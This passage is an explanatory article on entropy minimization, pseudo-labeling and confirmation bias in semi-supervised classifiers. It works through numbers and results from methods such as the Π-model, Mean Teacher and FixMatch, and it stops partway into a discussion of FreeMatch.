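# Entropy minimization and confirmation bias in semi-supervised learning

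## Learning from unlabeled data, and why consistency alone is not enough

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a large set of unlabeled ones. It suits problems where examples are easy to collect but hard to label. A hospital, for instance, may have thousands of scans but specialist annotations for only a few dozen. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, give 1 to 10 percent as a typical labeled share.

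Many semi-supervised methods use unlabeled examples to train a model to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of an input and to be confident in its answers. Training for confidence is called entropy minimization. It stops the model from achieving consistency by staying uncertain about every input, but it can also make the model more confident in its early mistakes, which is known as confirmation bias.

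The model is usually a classifier. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class, perhaps 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". On labeled examples, training lowers the cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5, and 4.605 if it was 0.01. An unlabeled example has no known correct class, so this loss cannot be computed, and training has to use the example some other way.

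### Why unlabeled data need an assumption

It is not obvious that unlabeled examples can help. Four photographs, each of a cat or a dog, can be labeled in sixteen ways, and looking at them without further knowledge rules out none of the sixteen. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) surveys several theorems that make this precise. In one, the parameters that govern which inputs occur are independent of those that govern how labels depend on inputs, so an observer who reasons by Bayes' rule learns nothing about the labeling rule from any number of unlabeled inputs. In another, the set of possible inputs is finite and every labeling is allowed. No semi-supervised method can then need fewer labels than a supervised method that fits its labeled examples perfectly, provided the supervised method is allowed twice the error rate and twice the probability of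 exceeding it.

Whether unlabeled data help also depends on the direction of cause and effect. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), if the inputs cause the label, their distribution should hold no information about how the label depends on them, so semi-supervised learning should be futile. If the label causes the inputs, as an illness causes its symptoms, the distribution of symptoms can contain information about the illness. Mey and Loog note that even when the inputs cause the label, unlabeled data show which inputs are common, and so where a classifier's errors would matter most. The gains from that alone are modest.

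To learn more from unlabeled data, a method has to assume that where inputs lie is related to their labels. The usual assumption, called the cluster assumption, is that examples of one class lie together and few examples lie near the boundary between classes. The standard illustration is a scatter plot of two interlocking crescents, with three labeled points on each. A model trained on only the six labeled points may draw a boundary that cuts through both crescents. Adding the unlabeled points reveals the gap between the crescents, so the labels are needed only to identify each crescent's class. A boundary that follows the gap classifies nearly every point correctly.

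When the assumption fails, unlabeled data may do harm. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, trained classifiers on six animal classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they drew the unlabeled photographs from classes outside those six, some semi-supervised methods made more errors than a model trained without unlabeled data. They did not retune the methods for this test, so some of the extra errors may have been avoidable.

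### Consistency regularization

If few examples lie near a class boundary, a small change to an example should rarely carry it across one. Consistency regularization turns this into a loss that penalizes a model for changing its prediction when the input or the network is slightly altered. Augmentations alter the input in ways that should leave the label unchanged, such as shifting an image by two pixels or mirroring it. Changes to the network usually come from dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass.

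A simple version is the Π-model, which Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, built and named. The network processes each input twice, with fresh augmentation and fresh dropout each time, and produces two lists of probabilities, z and z̃. For a batch of B inputs and C classes, the loss is

loss = −(1/B) Σ ln z[y] + w · (1/(C·B)) Σ ‖z − z̃‖²

The first sum is the cross-entropy over the labeled inputs only, where y is the correct class. The second uses no labels and adds up the squared differences between the two lists for all inputs. The unlabeled weight w sets how much the second sum counts. Suppose a two-class model outputs (0.8, 0.2) on the first pass and (0.6, 0.4) on the second. Each entry changes by 0.2, so the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and dividing by the two classes gives a consistency loss of 0.04.

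This loss applies the cluster assumption. If the decision boundary runs through a dense group of examples, augmentation moves many of them across it, and each change raises the loss. A boundary in an empty region adds almost nothing to the loss, so training tends to push the boundary out of dense regions. *FixMatch* (2020) recounts other versions of the idea that use a different measure of distance or stronger augmentation. More recently, *Semi-Supervised 3D Segmentation for Type-B Aortic Dissection with Slim UNETR* (2025), a paper on medical scans, justifies consistency training with the same reasoning about the boundary.

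How much consistency training helps depends a good deal on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Laine and Aila cut the error rate from 34.85 percent with labels alone to 12.36 percent with the Π-model. Oliver and colleagues repeated the comparison on a different network and gave each method, including the label-only baseline, 1,000 tuning trials. In this fairer test, the Π-model cut the error rate from 20.26 to 16.37 percent, an improvement of about 4 percentage points instead of more than 22.

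In the Π-model the network supplies its own target, and that target shifts with every training step. Mean Teacher, a method from Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, steadies it. A second copy of the network, the teacher, supplies the targets, and its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) are a running average of the weights of the network in training, the student:

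θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Here θₜ and θ′ₜ are the student's and teacher's weights at step t. For most of training α is 0.999, so the teacher's weights are an average of the student's over roughly the last thousand steps. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, Tarvainen and Valpola measured error rates of 27.77 percent for training on the labels alone, 9.69 percent for the Π-model and 4.35 percent for Mean Teacher.

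### Answers that are consistent and worthless

The consistency loss compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model can score perfectly without learning anything about the inputs. The table shows three models' answers to the same yes/no question, asked twice, as probabilities of "yes" and "no", in that order.

| Model | First pass | Second pass | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50/50 to everything | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
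| Answers "yes" to everything | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Has learned something, wavers a little | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.01 |

The only useful model has the highest consistency loss. If half of the true answers are "yes", the other two are no more accurate than a coin flip, yet their consistency loss is already zero, so training cannot reduce it further. Mean Teacher does not fix this problem. If the student gives one fixed answer for long enough, the teacher eventually gives it too, and the difference between them is again zero.

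These solutions occur in practice. Laine and Aila found that if the unlabeled weight rose too quickly at the start of training, the network easily got stuck in a "degenerate solution" with no meaningful classification. *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), which deals with unlabeled examples from classes with no labeled examples, notes that the network can assign every example to a single class early in training and adds a penalty to discourage this.

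Labeled examples discourage a model from answering 50/50 to everything. Such a model has a cross-entropy of 0.693 on each labeled yes/no example, and training will push it away from that answer. But according to Laine and Aila, the cross-entropy fixes the model's output only around labeled inputs, while the consistency loss makes the output flat around every input. Far from any labeled input, a constant output of 0.5 therefore gives as low a consistency loss as a constant output of 0.9.

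Consistency training with a squared-difference loss may not carry the right answer from a labeled point across the whole cluster, because the loss penalizes gradual changes only lightly. Imagine a chain of neighboring examples that leads away from a labeled one, and suppose that augmentation can turn each example into something like the next. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.5 between two neighbors, the loss there is 0.4² = 0.16. If it drops by 0.04 at each of ten steps, the losses sum to 10 × 0.04² = 0.016, a tenth as much. A model can therefore be right near its labels and gradually become noncommittal farther out, with very little loss.

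Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give conditions that exclude the constant answer even without labels. They look for the classifier with the lowest consistency loss, under the constraint that it predict every class often enough. A classifier that always answers "yes" never predicts "no", so it fails the constraint. Their main assumption, expansion, is related to the cluster assumption. It requires any group holding up to half of a class to have a neighborhood at least c times as large as the group, with c greater than 1. Suppose that c is 1.5, that allowed alterations change the true class for fewer than 1 percent of examples, and that every class makes up more than 4 percent of the data. Their theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 3 percent, up to a swap of class names, because unlabeled data cannot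 show which group is "cat" and which is "dog". The theorem concerns classifiers that output a class and no probability, so the 50/50 answer cannot arise.

Real classifiers output probabilities, and the common safeguard for them is to require confident predictions. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) adds a second loss for this purpose, because its consistency loss puts no restriction on any single prediction, which may therefore be "a trivial solution". The second loss comes from the same researchers' *Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning* (2016) and is lowest when one class has all the probability. For two classes, it equals −0.5 when the prediction is 50/50 and −1 when it is certain. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, the error rate was 5.44 percent with labels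 alone, 0.76 percent with the consistency loss and 0.55 percent with both losses. Adding the second loss also reduced the standard deviation across five runs from 0.61 to 0.16 percentage points, a larger drop than in the average error. That would fit a safeguard that mostly prevents the occasional bad run, although five runs are too few to settle it.

The Π-model and Mean Teacher both beat label-only training without a confidence term, probably because a network uses the same weights for every input, so what it learns near labeled examples also changes its predictions elsewhere. In Oliver and colleagues' comparison, the best consistency method on CIFAR-10 was virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change to an input that would change the prediction most. It reduced the error rate from 20.26 percent with label-only training to 13.86 percent, and adding a confidence term reduced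 it only slightly further, to 13.13 percent.

### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of confidence is entropy, which describes how spread out a predicted distribution is. If the model gives class k the probability pₖ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. For a yes/no question it takes these values:

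| Probability of the favored answer | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 |

Adding the entropy of each unlabeled example's prediction to the loss penalizes a 50/50 prediction most. It does not penalize a model that predicts "yes" with certainty for every example, because the entropy of those predictions is zero. Such a model is both consistent and confident, so only the labels, or a rule about how often each class should appear, count against it.

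Entropy also doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a prediction of 0.99 for the wrong class scores exactly as well as 0.99 for the right one. Suppose the correct answer for an unlabeled photograph is "no", but the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The consistency loss lets the model stay this undecided as long as its prediction is steady. Minimizing entropy can push the probability of "yes" to 0.99. The entropy then falls from 0.673 to 0.056, which looks like progress, but the cross-entropy, which can't be computed without the label, rises from 0.916 to 4.605.

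## The entropy term and pseudo-labels

The usual form of the entropy term comes from *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). Grandvalet and Bengio started with the standard way of fitting a classifier, choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and showed that unlabeled examples do not affect that choice. They then assumed that the classes overlap little and derived the entropy term from this assumption.

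### From likelihood to entropy

Grandvalet and Bengio represent each label as the set of classes that could be correct. The set contains only "cat" for a labeled photograph of a cat, and every class for an unlabeled photograph. An example's contribution to the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to its set. If the model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the labeled photograph contributes ln 0.9 = −0.105. The unlabeled one contributes ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0, and it would contribute 0 for any other prediction because the probabilities add up to one. Therefore, if labels are missing at random, meaning that the absence of a label gives no hint about the class, maximizing the likelihood gives the same model with or without the unlabeled examples.

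Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little so that unlabeled examples could influence training. They chose this assumption because earlier statistical work had shown that unlabeled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. They measured overlap by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average entropy of the label once the input is known. It is zero if the input always determines the class.

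In Bayesian statistics, such an assumption takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution that favors some parameter values before any data arrive. Many priors favor low entropy. Grandvalet and Bengio fixed the average value that H(Y|X) should have and chose the prior that assumes as little as possible beyond that:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−λ H(Y|X))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and a larger λ expresses a stronger belief that the classes are separate. The true value of H(Y|X) depends on how the inputs are distributed, which a classifier does not model, so they replaced it with the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabeled examples. Adding the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood gives the criterion that training should maximize:

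C(θ, λ) = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λ Σ H(xᵢ)

The first sum runs over the labeled examples and the second over the unlabeled ones, where H(xᵢ) is the entropy of the prediction for input xᵢ. Maximizing C means minimizing the cross-entropy on labeled data plus λ times the entropy on unlabeled data, so λ is the weight on the unlabeled term. At λ = 0 the unlabeled examples again have no effect.

Prediction entropy is a reasonable substitute for class overlap only if the predictions vary smoothly. A very flexible classifier can predict every training example with certainty and switch abruptly from one class to the other in the small spaces between examples. Its entropy on those examples is then low wherever the boundary lies. Grandvalet and Bengio added a penalty on large weights to prevent this. Neural networks are especially flexible, and Ouali and colleagues note that these networks can quickly become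 very confident just by producing large logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. According to their survey, entropy minimization is not competitive on its own but works well when combined with other methods.

An earlier working paper, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy* (2004), describes a simple case in which a straight boundary can separate two classes. As the penalty on weights shrinks toward zero, the best solution approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest example, labeled or unlabeled. Training may not find this solution because the criterion can have several local maxima.

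### Self-training and the choice of λ

Self-training is a much older method, and *Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) traces it to Scudder's work in 1965. A model learns from the labeled examples, labels the unlabeled ones, trains on those labels, and repeats. Grandvalet and Bengio identified self-training with their criterion at λ = 1. The two are connected because −H = Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the average log-likelihood of a label drawn at random from the model's prediction. At λ = 1, an unlabeled example therefore counts as much as a labeled one, although its label comes from the model.

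Grandvalet and Bengio expected a smaller λ to help because it limits the influence of the unlabeled examples. With 50 labeled examples, 5,000 unlabeled examples and λ = 1, the criterion would contain a hundred terms based on the model's predictions for every term based on a real label.

They also expected that raising λ slowly during training would help. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. At λ = 0, its criterion has no local maxima in which training could get stuck. With the entropy term, many different combinations of predictions can be local maxima, because the term rewards a confident "yes" and a confident "no" equally for every unlabeled example. If λ starts at zero, training first finds the solution that fits the labels, and the model's first predictions for unlabeled examples come from that solution.

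In their chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), Grandvalet and Bengio give a procedure that follows this path. It assigns each unlabeled example a soft label, meaning a probability for every class, by raising the model's probabilities to the power 1/(1 − λ) and rescaling them to add up to one. A prediction of 0.6 for "yes" gives these labels:

| λ | Label for "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
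| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |
| approaching 1 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0 the label equals the prediction, so the model learns nothing new from it. As λ rises, the label approaches a hard label, which gives one class all the probability.

### Experiments with the entropy term

Grandvalet and Bengio tested the criterion on artificial data with two classes. Each class was a cloud of points in 50 dimensions that followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the distance between the clouds determined how much they overlapped. The training sets had 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabeled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. Averaged over 75 combinations of settings, the error rates were:

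| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labels only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with the entropy term | 14.1% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression, all labels known | 10.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 7.7% |

The mixture model estimates how the inputs of each class are distributed, using both labeled and unlabeled examples. Although it had the correct form for these data and started from the true parameters, it did worse than logistic regression on average because it has many more parameters to estimate. It became the most accurate of the semi-supervised methods only with very large amounts of unlabeled data. When Grandvalet and Bengio replaced 2 percent of the examples with widely scattered outliers, the mixture model did worse than training on labeled examples alone at every sample size, while the entropy term still helped.

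On average, the entropy term reduced the error of logistic regression by 0.8 percentage points, less than a fifth of the 4.5-point reduction that knowing all the labels would have given. This average includes settings in which the classes overlap heavily, where the theory predicts little benefit. When the lowest possible error was 5 percent, three unlabeled examples for every labeled one were enough for a considerable improvement.

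Another experiment used data that violated the cluster assumption. The two clouds were the same as before, but an example's class depended on which of its first two coordinates was larger, so the true boundary cut through the middle of both clouds. The mixture model's error rose steadily as unlabeled examples were added. Logistic regression with the entropy term did almost exactly as well as with labels alone, because cross-validation set λ close to zero.

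A boundary in the gap between the two clouds would give confident, low-entropy predictions, but about half of them would be wrong. Cross-validation could detect these errors only because it compared predictions with known labels. Entropy alone would not have revealed them.

The one test on real data was less conclusive. Grandvalet and Bengio used 375 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions, and labeled a tenth of them. The entropy term reduced the error from 53.6 to 52.0 percent, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements. People misclassify about 20 percent of the same photographs.

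### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction on an unlabeled example, used as if it were the true label. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied this idea to deep neural networks. At every training step, the network predicts the class of each unlabeled example in the batch, and the most probable class becomes a hard label. A prediction of 0.6 for "yes" thus becomes a label of 1 for "yes". The loss is

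loss = cross-entropy on labels + α(t) · cross-entropy on pseudo-labels

where the unlabeled weight α(t) starts at zero and rises during training. Lee tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer:

| Labeled digits | Error, labels only | Error with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% |
| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% |
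| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% |

Lee used another 1,000 labeled digits to choose some of the settings. The result for 100 labels therefore relied on eleven times as many.

Pseudo-labels also made the network more confident. With 600 labels, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabeled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on test digits. Lee concluded that training with pseudo-labels is equivalent to adding the entropy term.

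Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, propose an explanation for why both methods do well on standard image datasets. The people who build these datasets usually leave out ambiguous images, which reduces the overlap between classes. In the paper's model, S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each annotator chooses class k with probability pₖ, they all agree with probability Σ pₖˢ. An unlabeled image from such a dataset is informative because its inclusion shows that the annotators agreed on its class.

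Training can then maximize the logarithm of this probability, and the entropy term and pseudo-labels both give lower bounds on that logarithm. With two annotators and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the annotators agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, whose logarithm is −0.198. The entropy term gives a bound of −0.325, and the pseudo-label gives 2 ln 0.9 = −0.211.

Ganev and Aitchison tested the explanation on photographs of galaxies, each with about 50 labels from volunteers. They built one collection from the images the volunteers agreed on most and another without this selection, and trained on each with an objective based on their model. Adding unlabeled images clearly reduced the error on the selected collection. On the unselected one, a few unlabeled images reduced the error very slightly, but large numbers made it much worse. Good results on carefully selected images may therefore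 overstate how well these methods work on ordinary data. The methods may still help on unselected data when its classes are well separated.

### How strongly each method changes a prediction

The entropy term and pseudo-labels both make a model more certain of the answer it already favors, but they affect different predictions most strongly. A yes/no classifier shows the difference. The network produces a logit z, and the probability of "yes" is

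p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit z of zero gives p = 0.5, and a higher z gives a higher p. Gradient descent changes z in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The push on z is this amount before scaling by the learning rate.

For the entropy H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the derivative with respect to p is −ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives

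push from the entropy term = z · p(1 − p)

If the model favors "yes", the hard pseudo-label is "yes" and the loss is −ln p. Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p), so

push from a hard pseudo-label = 1 − p

| Probability of "yes" | Logit z | Entropy push | Pseudo-label push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

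The entropy push is close to zero when p is near 0.5, peaks at about 0.22 when p is 0.82, and falls again as p approaches 1. The pseudo-label push is largest when p is near 0.5. If p drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the pseudo-label changes to "no" and the push changes from 0.49 upward to 0.49 downward. Small chance variations early in training can therefore decide whether an uncertain prediction moves toward "yes" or "no".

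Like the entropy itself, neither push depends on the true answer. At p = 0.6, a true label of "yes" would push z up by 0.40, exactly as the pseudo-label does, while a true label of "no" would push it down by 0.60. Suppose the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Then "yes" is correct for 60 percent of such examples, and the average push from true labels would be 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0, so p would stay at 0.6. The entropy term and pseudo-labels would both raise p, making the model overconfident. Majority-vote rewards also reinforce a language model's existing tendency, because they reward answers that match its own most frequent answer.

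Overconfidence need not make the classifier less accurate, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Suppose a boundary runs along the edge of a cluster, with 30 examples just on the "yes" side at p = 0.6 and 5 just on the "no" side at p = 0.4. If they all share one adjustable constant in the logit, their pseudo-labels push it up by 30 × 0.40 = 12 and down by 5 × 0.40 = 2. The boundary moves away from the larger group, toward emptier space. Once it passes the five "no" examples, their predictions change to "yes", which is correct if the cluster assumption holds and wrong if they really belong to the other class.

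Grandvalet and Bengio acknowledge in their working paper that the entropy term drives probabilities "toward over-confidence", but argue that it can still improve the decision boundary. Schmutz and colleagues show the effect on probabilities in a small example with two partly overlapping classes. A network trained on labels alone learned the correct probabilities, while networks trained with the entropy term or pseudo-labels underestimated the probability of one class in part of the range.

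Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, found the same trade-off in three more recent methods based on pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, all three were more accurate than label-only training but worse calibrated. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to hard pseudo-labels, which minimize the min-entropy, −ln(max pₖ), instead of the ordinary entropy. Both are zero when one class has probability 1, but as the table shows, one pushes predictions much more strongly than the other. Lee's claim of equivalence and the identification of self-training with λ = 1 are therefore only approximate when the labels are hard.

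Researchers disagree about which push is better. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) favors the entropy term because it has little effect on uncertain predictions early in training, so the labeled loss can shape them first. But in its tests on heart scans, adding the entropy term to a plain network trained with three fully labeled images lowered the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline and is at most 100, from 57.42 to 43.01. With ten, the score rose from 78.17 to 80.63. The paper suggests that three images were too few to rule out trivial solutions. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, object that the entropy push fades as predictions become certain. They consider confident predictions the most reliable to learn from, and propose a version that gives them more influence.

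The better choice may also depend on how long self-training continues. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyzed linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. With few rounds of relabeling, fairly hard labels worked well if the model kept only its more reliable predictions. With many rounds, soft labels and small updates worked better. When one class was much more common than the other, self-training performed much worse than training with true labels. Takahashi nearly closed this gap by moving gradually from soft to hard labels and keeping the classifier's constant term at its initial value.

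The pushes also explain why many methods use a confidence threshold, the probability a prediction must reach before its pseudo-label enters training. In the yes/no classifier, a threshold of 0.9 excludes predictions near 0.5, where hard labels push most strongly and are most often wrong, so each remaining pseudo-label pushes by at most 0.10. A threshold cannot remove a confident mistake. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the answer is "no", a true label would push z down by 0.99, while the pseudo-label pushes it up by 0.01. The mistake hardly grows, but nothing in the unlabeled loss for that example corrects it.

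## Combining the two losses and setting the weight and threshold

Training on a pseudo-label that passes a high confidence threshold barely changes the prediction it came from. FixMatch, a 2020 algorithm from researchers at Google, gets a stronger training signal by taking the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and training the model to predict it from a heavily altered copy. This combines consistency regularization and entropy minimization in a single loss.

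### The FixMatch algorithm

For each unlabeled image in a batch, the algorithm in *FixMatch* takes these steps:

1. Make a weakly altered copy by mirroring the image half of the time and shifting it by up to 12.5 percent.
2. Compute the model's class probabilities q for this copy.
3. If the largest probability is below the threshold τ, leave the image out of this training step.
4. Otherwise, take the most probable class k as a hard pseudo-label.
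5. Make a strongly altered copy with random changes such as rotation or a shift in color, and blank out a random patch.
6. Train the model to predict class k for the strong copy.

For B labeled and μB unlabeled images, the loss is

loss = −(1/B) Σ ln p[y] − w · (1/(μB)) Σ 1(max q ≥ τ) · ln s[k]

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy on labeled images. In the second, s is the list of probabilities for the strong copy, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. FixMatch uses 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images per step, a threshold τ of 0.95 and a weight w of 1 on the unlabeled loss.

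Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong one. The image passes the threshold, its loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.511, and the gradient on the "cat" logit has magnitude 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Training on the weak copy would have given a magnitude of only 0.03. If the model had given "cat" 0.94 on the weak copy, the image would have had no effect at this step.

If a model gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, no image passes the threshold and the unlabeled loss is zero. FixMatch therefore does not push such a model toward confidence, as hard pseudo-labels without a threshold would. Training on the labeled images must first make some predictions confident, and the unlabeled loss then uses those predictions as targets. Even with the threshold, a model that predicts "cat" with certainty for every image has zero unlabeled loss.

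The difference between the two copies is essential. When *FixMatch* used weak alterations for both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45 percent and then fell to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing. With strong alterations for both, training diverged early. With no alteration in the labeling step, the model overfitted its own guessed labels.

### Sharpening instead of hard labels

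Two methods from 2019, MixMatch and UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation), use soft labels that they make more peaked. This operation, called sharpening, uses the same formula as Grandvalet and Bengio's soft labels, with a temperature T in place of 1 − λ:

sharpened pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A lower temperature T gives a more peaked label. *Feature Space Renormalization for Semi-supervised Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes sharpening in MixMatch as an implicit form of entropy minimization.

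MixMatch averages the predictions for several weakly altered copies of each image, sharpens the average and uses every image, however uncertain the prediction. It also blends images through mixup. UDA is closer to FixMatch because it labels a weakly altered copy, trains on a strongly altered one and ignores predictions below a confidence threshold.

When the model is unsure, a sharpened label changes the logit less than a hard label does. At T = 0.5, a yes/no prediction of 0.60 becomes a label of 0.69, which gives a gradient of size 0.09 on the logit, compared with 0.40 for a hard label. With a high threshold, the two hardly differ, because a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.997. This probably explains why *FixMatch* found no significant difference in error between sharpened and hard labels once a threshold was in place. Hard labels also remove the need to choose T.

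### How much the combination helps

*FixMatch* compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using the same codebase. The table gives error rates in percent, with the spread over five choices of labeled images. RandAugment and CTAugment are two ways of choosing the strong alterations. RandAugment picks their strength at random, while CTAugment adjusts it during training using the labeled images.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
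|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, with RandAugment | 64.01 ± 0.76 | 39.12 ± 0.77 | 12.74 ± 0.29 |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | not tested | 49.78 ± 0.43 | 16.09 ± 0.28 |
| MixMatch | 47.54 ± 11.50 | 11.05 ± 0.86 | 6.42 ± 0.10 |
| UDA | 29.05 ± 5.93 | 8.82 ± 1.08 | 4.88 ± 0.18 |
| FixMatch with RandAugment | 13.81 ± 3.37 | 5.07 ± 0.65 | 4.26 ± 0.05 |
| FixMatch with CTAugment | 11.39 ± 3.35 | 5.07 ± 0.33 | 4.31 ± 0.15 |

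With 250 labels, plain pseudo-labeling made more errors than training on only the labeled images with strong alterations. Some of FixMatch's lead over pseudo-labeling therefore comes from the alterations and doesn't depend on unlabeled data. Most of the lead comes from adding the unlabeled images, which cut the error from 39.12 to 5.07 percent with the same alterations.

Results with 40 labels vary widely, and the choice of labeled images is only one reason. *FixMatch* trained five times on a single set of 40 labels, changing only the random seed, and the error ranged from 5.46 to 13.32 percent. With one label per class, sixteen runs reached accuracies between 49 and 85 percent. In another test with ten labeled images, median accuracy was 78 percent when the images were very typical of their classes, but 10 percent, no better than guessing, when they were very unusual. The images were ranked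 by how typical they were using models trained with all the labels, so this is not a practical way to pick images for labeling.

### Setting the unlabeled weight

Many methods begin with an unlabeled weight near zero and raise it during training. This is called a ramp-up. Laine and Aila used the curve

w(t) = w_max · exp(−5(1 − t/T)²)

where t is the current step and T is now the length of the ramp. The weight starts below 1 percent of its final value, reaches 29 percent halfway through and then climbs quickly.

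Like Grandvalet and Bengio's gradual increase in λ, a ramp-up is meant to let the model learn from the labels before it learns from its own guesses. But the ramp-up depends only on how long training has run. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoftMatch* that it gives every pseudo-label the same weight at any one time, however confident the model is in it.

*FixMatch* found a ramp-up unnecessary and suggested that the threshold has the same effect. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95. The unlabeled loss is averaged over all 448 unlabeled images, including those that fail the threshold, so if 5 percent pass, it counts about as much as it would with a weight of 0.05 and no threshold. As the model grows more confident, more images pass and the effective weight approaches 1 without a schedule.

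This works only if early confidence is a reasonable sign that a prediction is correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, observed that a model may at first assign most unlabeled images to a single class, depending on its random starting weights. If it does so confidently, the threshold won't delay those labels, but a ramp-up would.

A weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.95 do not suit every dataset. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, *FixMatch* used a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0.7 when 10 percent of the images had labels. When only 1 percent had labels, it used a weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.9, and the model trained poorly until distribution alignment adjusted how often it predicted each class.

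### What the threshold does

A higher threshold should admit fewer pseudo-labels and a larger share of correct ones. *FixMatch* measured both at the end of training, on one set of 250 labels from CIFAR-10:

| Threshold | Test error | Unlabeled images used | Correct pseudo-labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.50 | 5.87% | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.8% | 94.7% |
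| 0.85 | 5.12% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 0.90 | 4.90% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.1% | 97.9% |

*FixMatch* concludes that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this at the low end, where a threshold of 0.25 raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points. Between 0.75 and 0.99, however, the exact threshold hardly matters, since the errors differ by less than 0.3 points, about as much as they vary between sets of labeled images.

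Even with a threshold of 0.25, the model classified more than 93 percent of test images correctly, while removing the strong alterations ruined training. In this setting, the alterations therefore matter much more than the threshold. Even a threshold of 0.95 leaves many confident mistakes. At the end of training, about 3.4 percent of all unlabeled images still have a wrong pseudo-label with a probability of at least 0.95.

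The same threshold can admit very different pseudo-labels, depending on how confident the model is overall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, show this with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. The model's probability of "yes" for input x is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βx))

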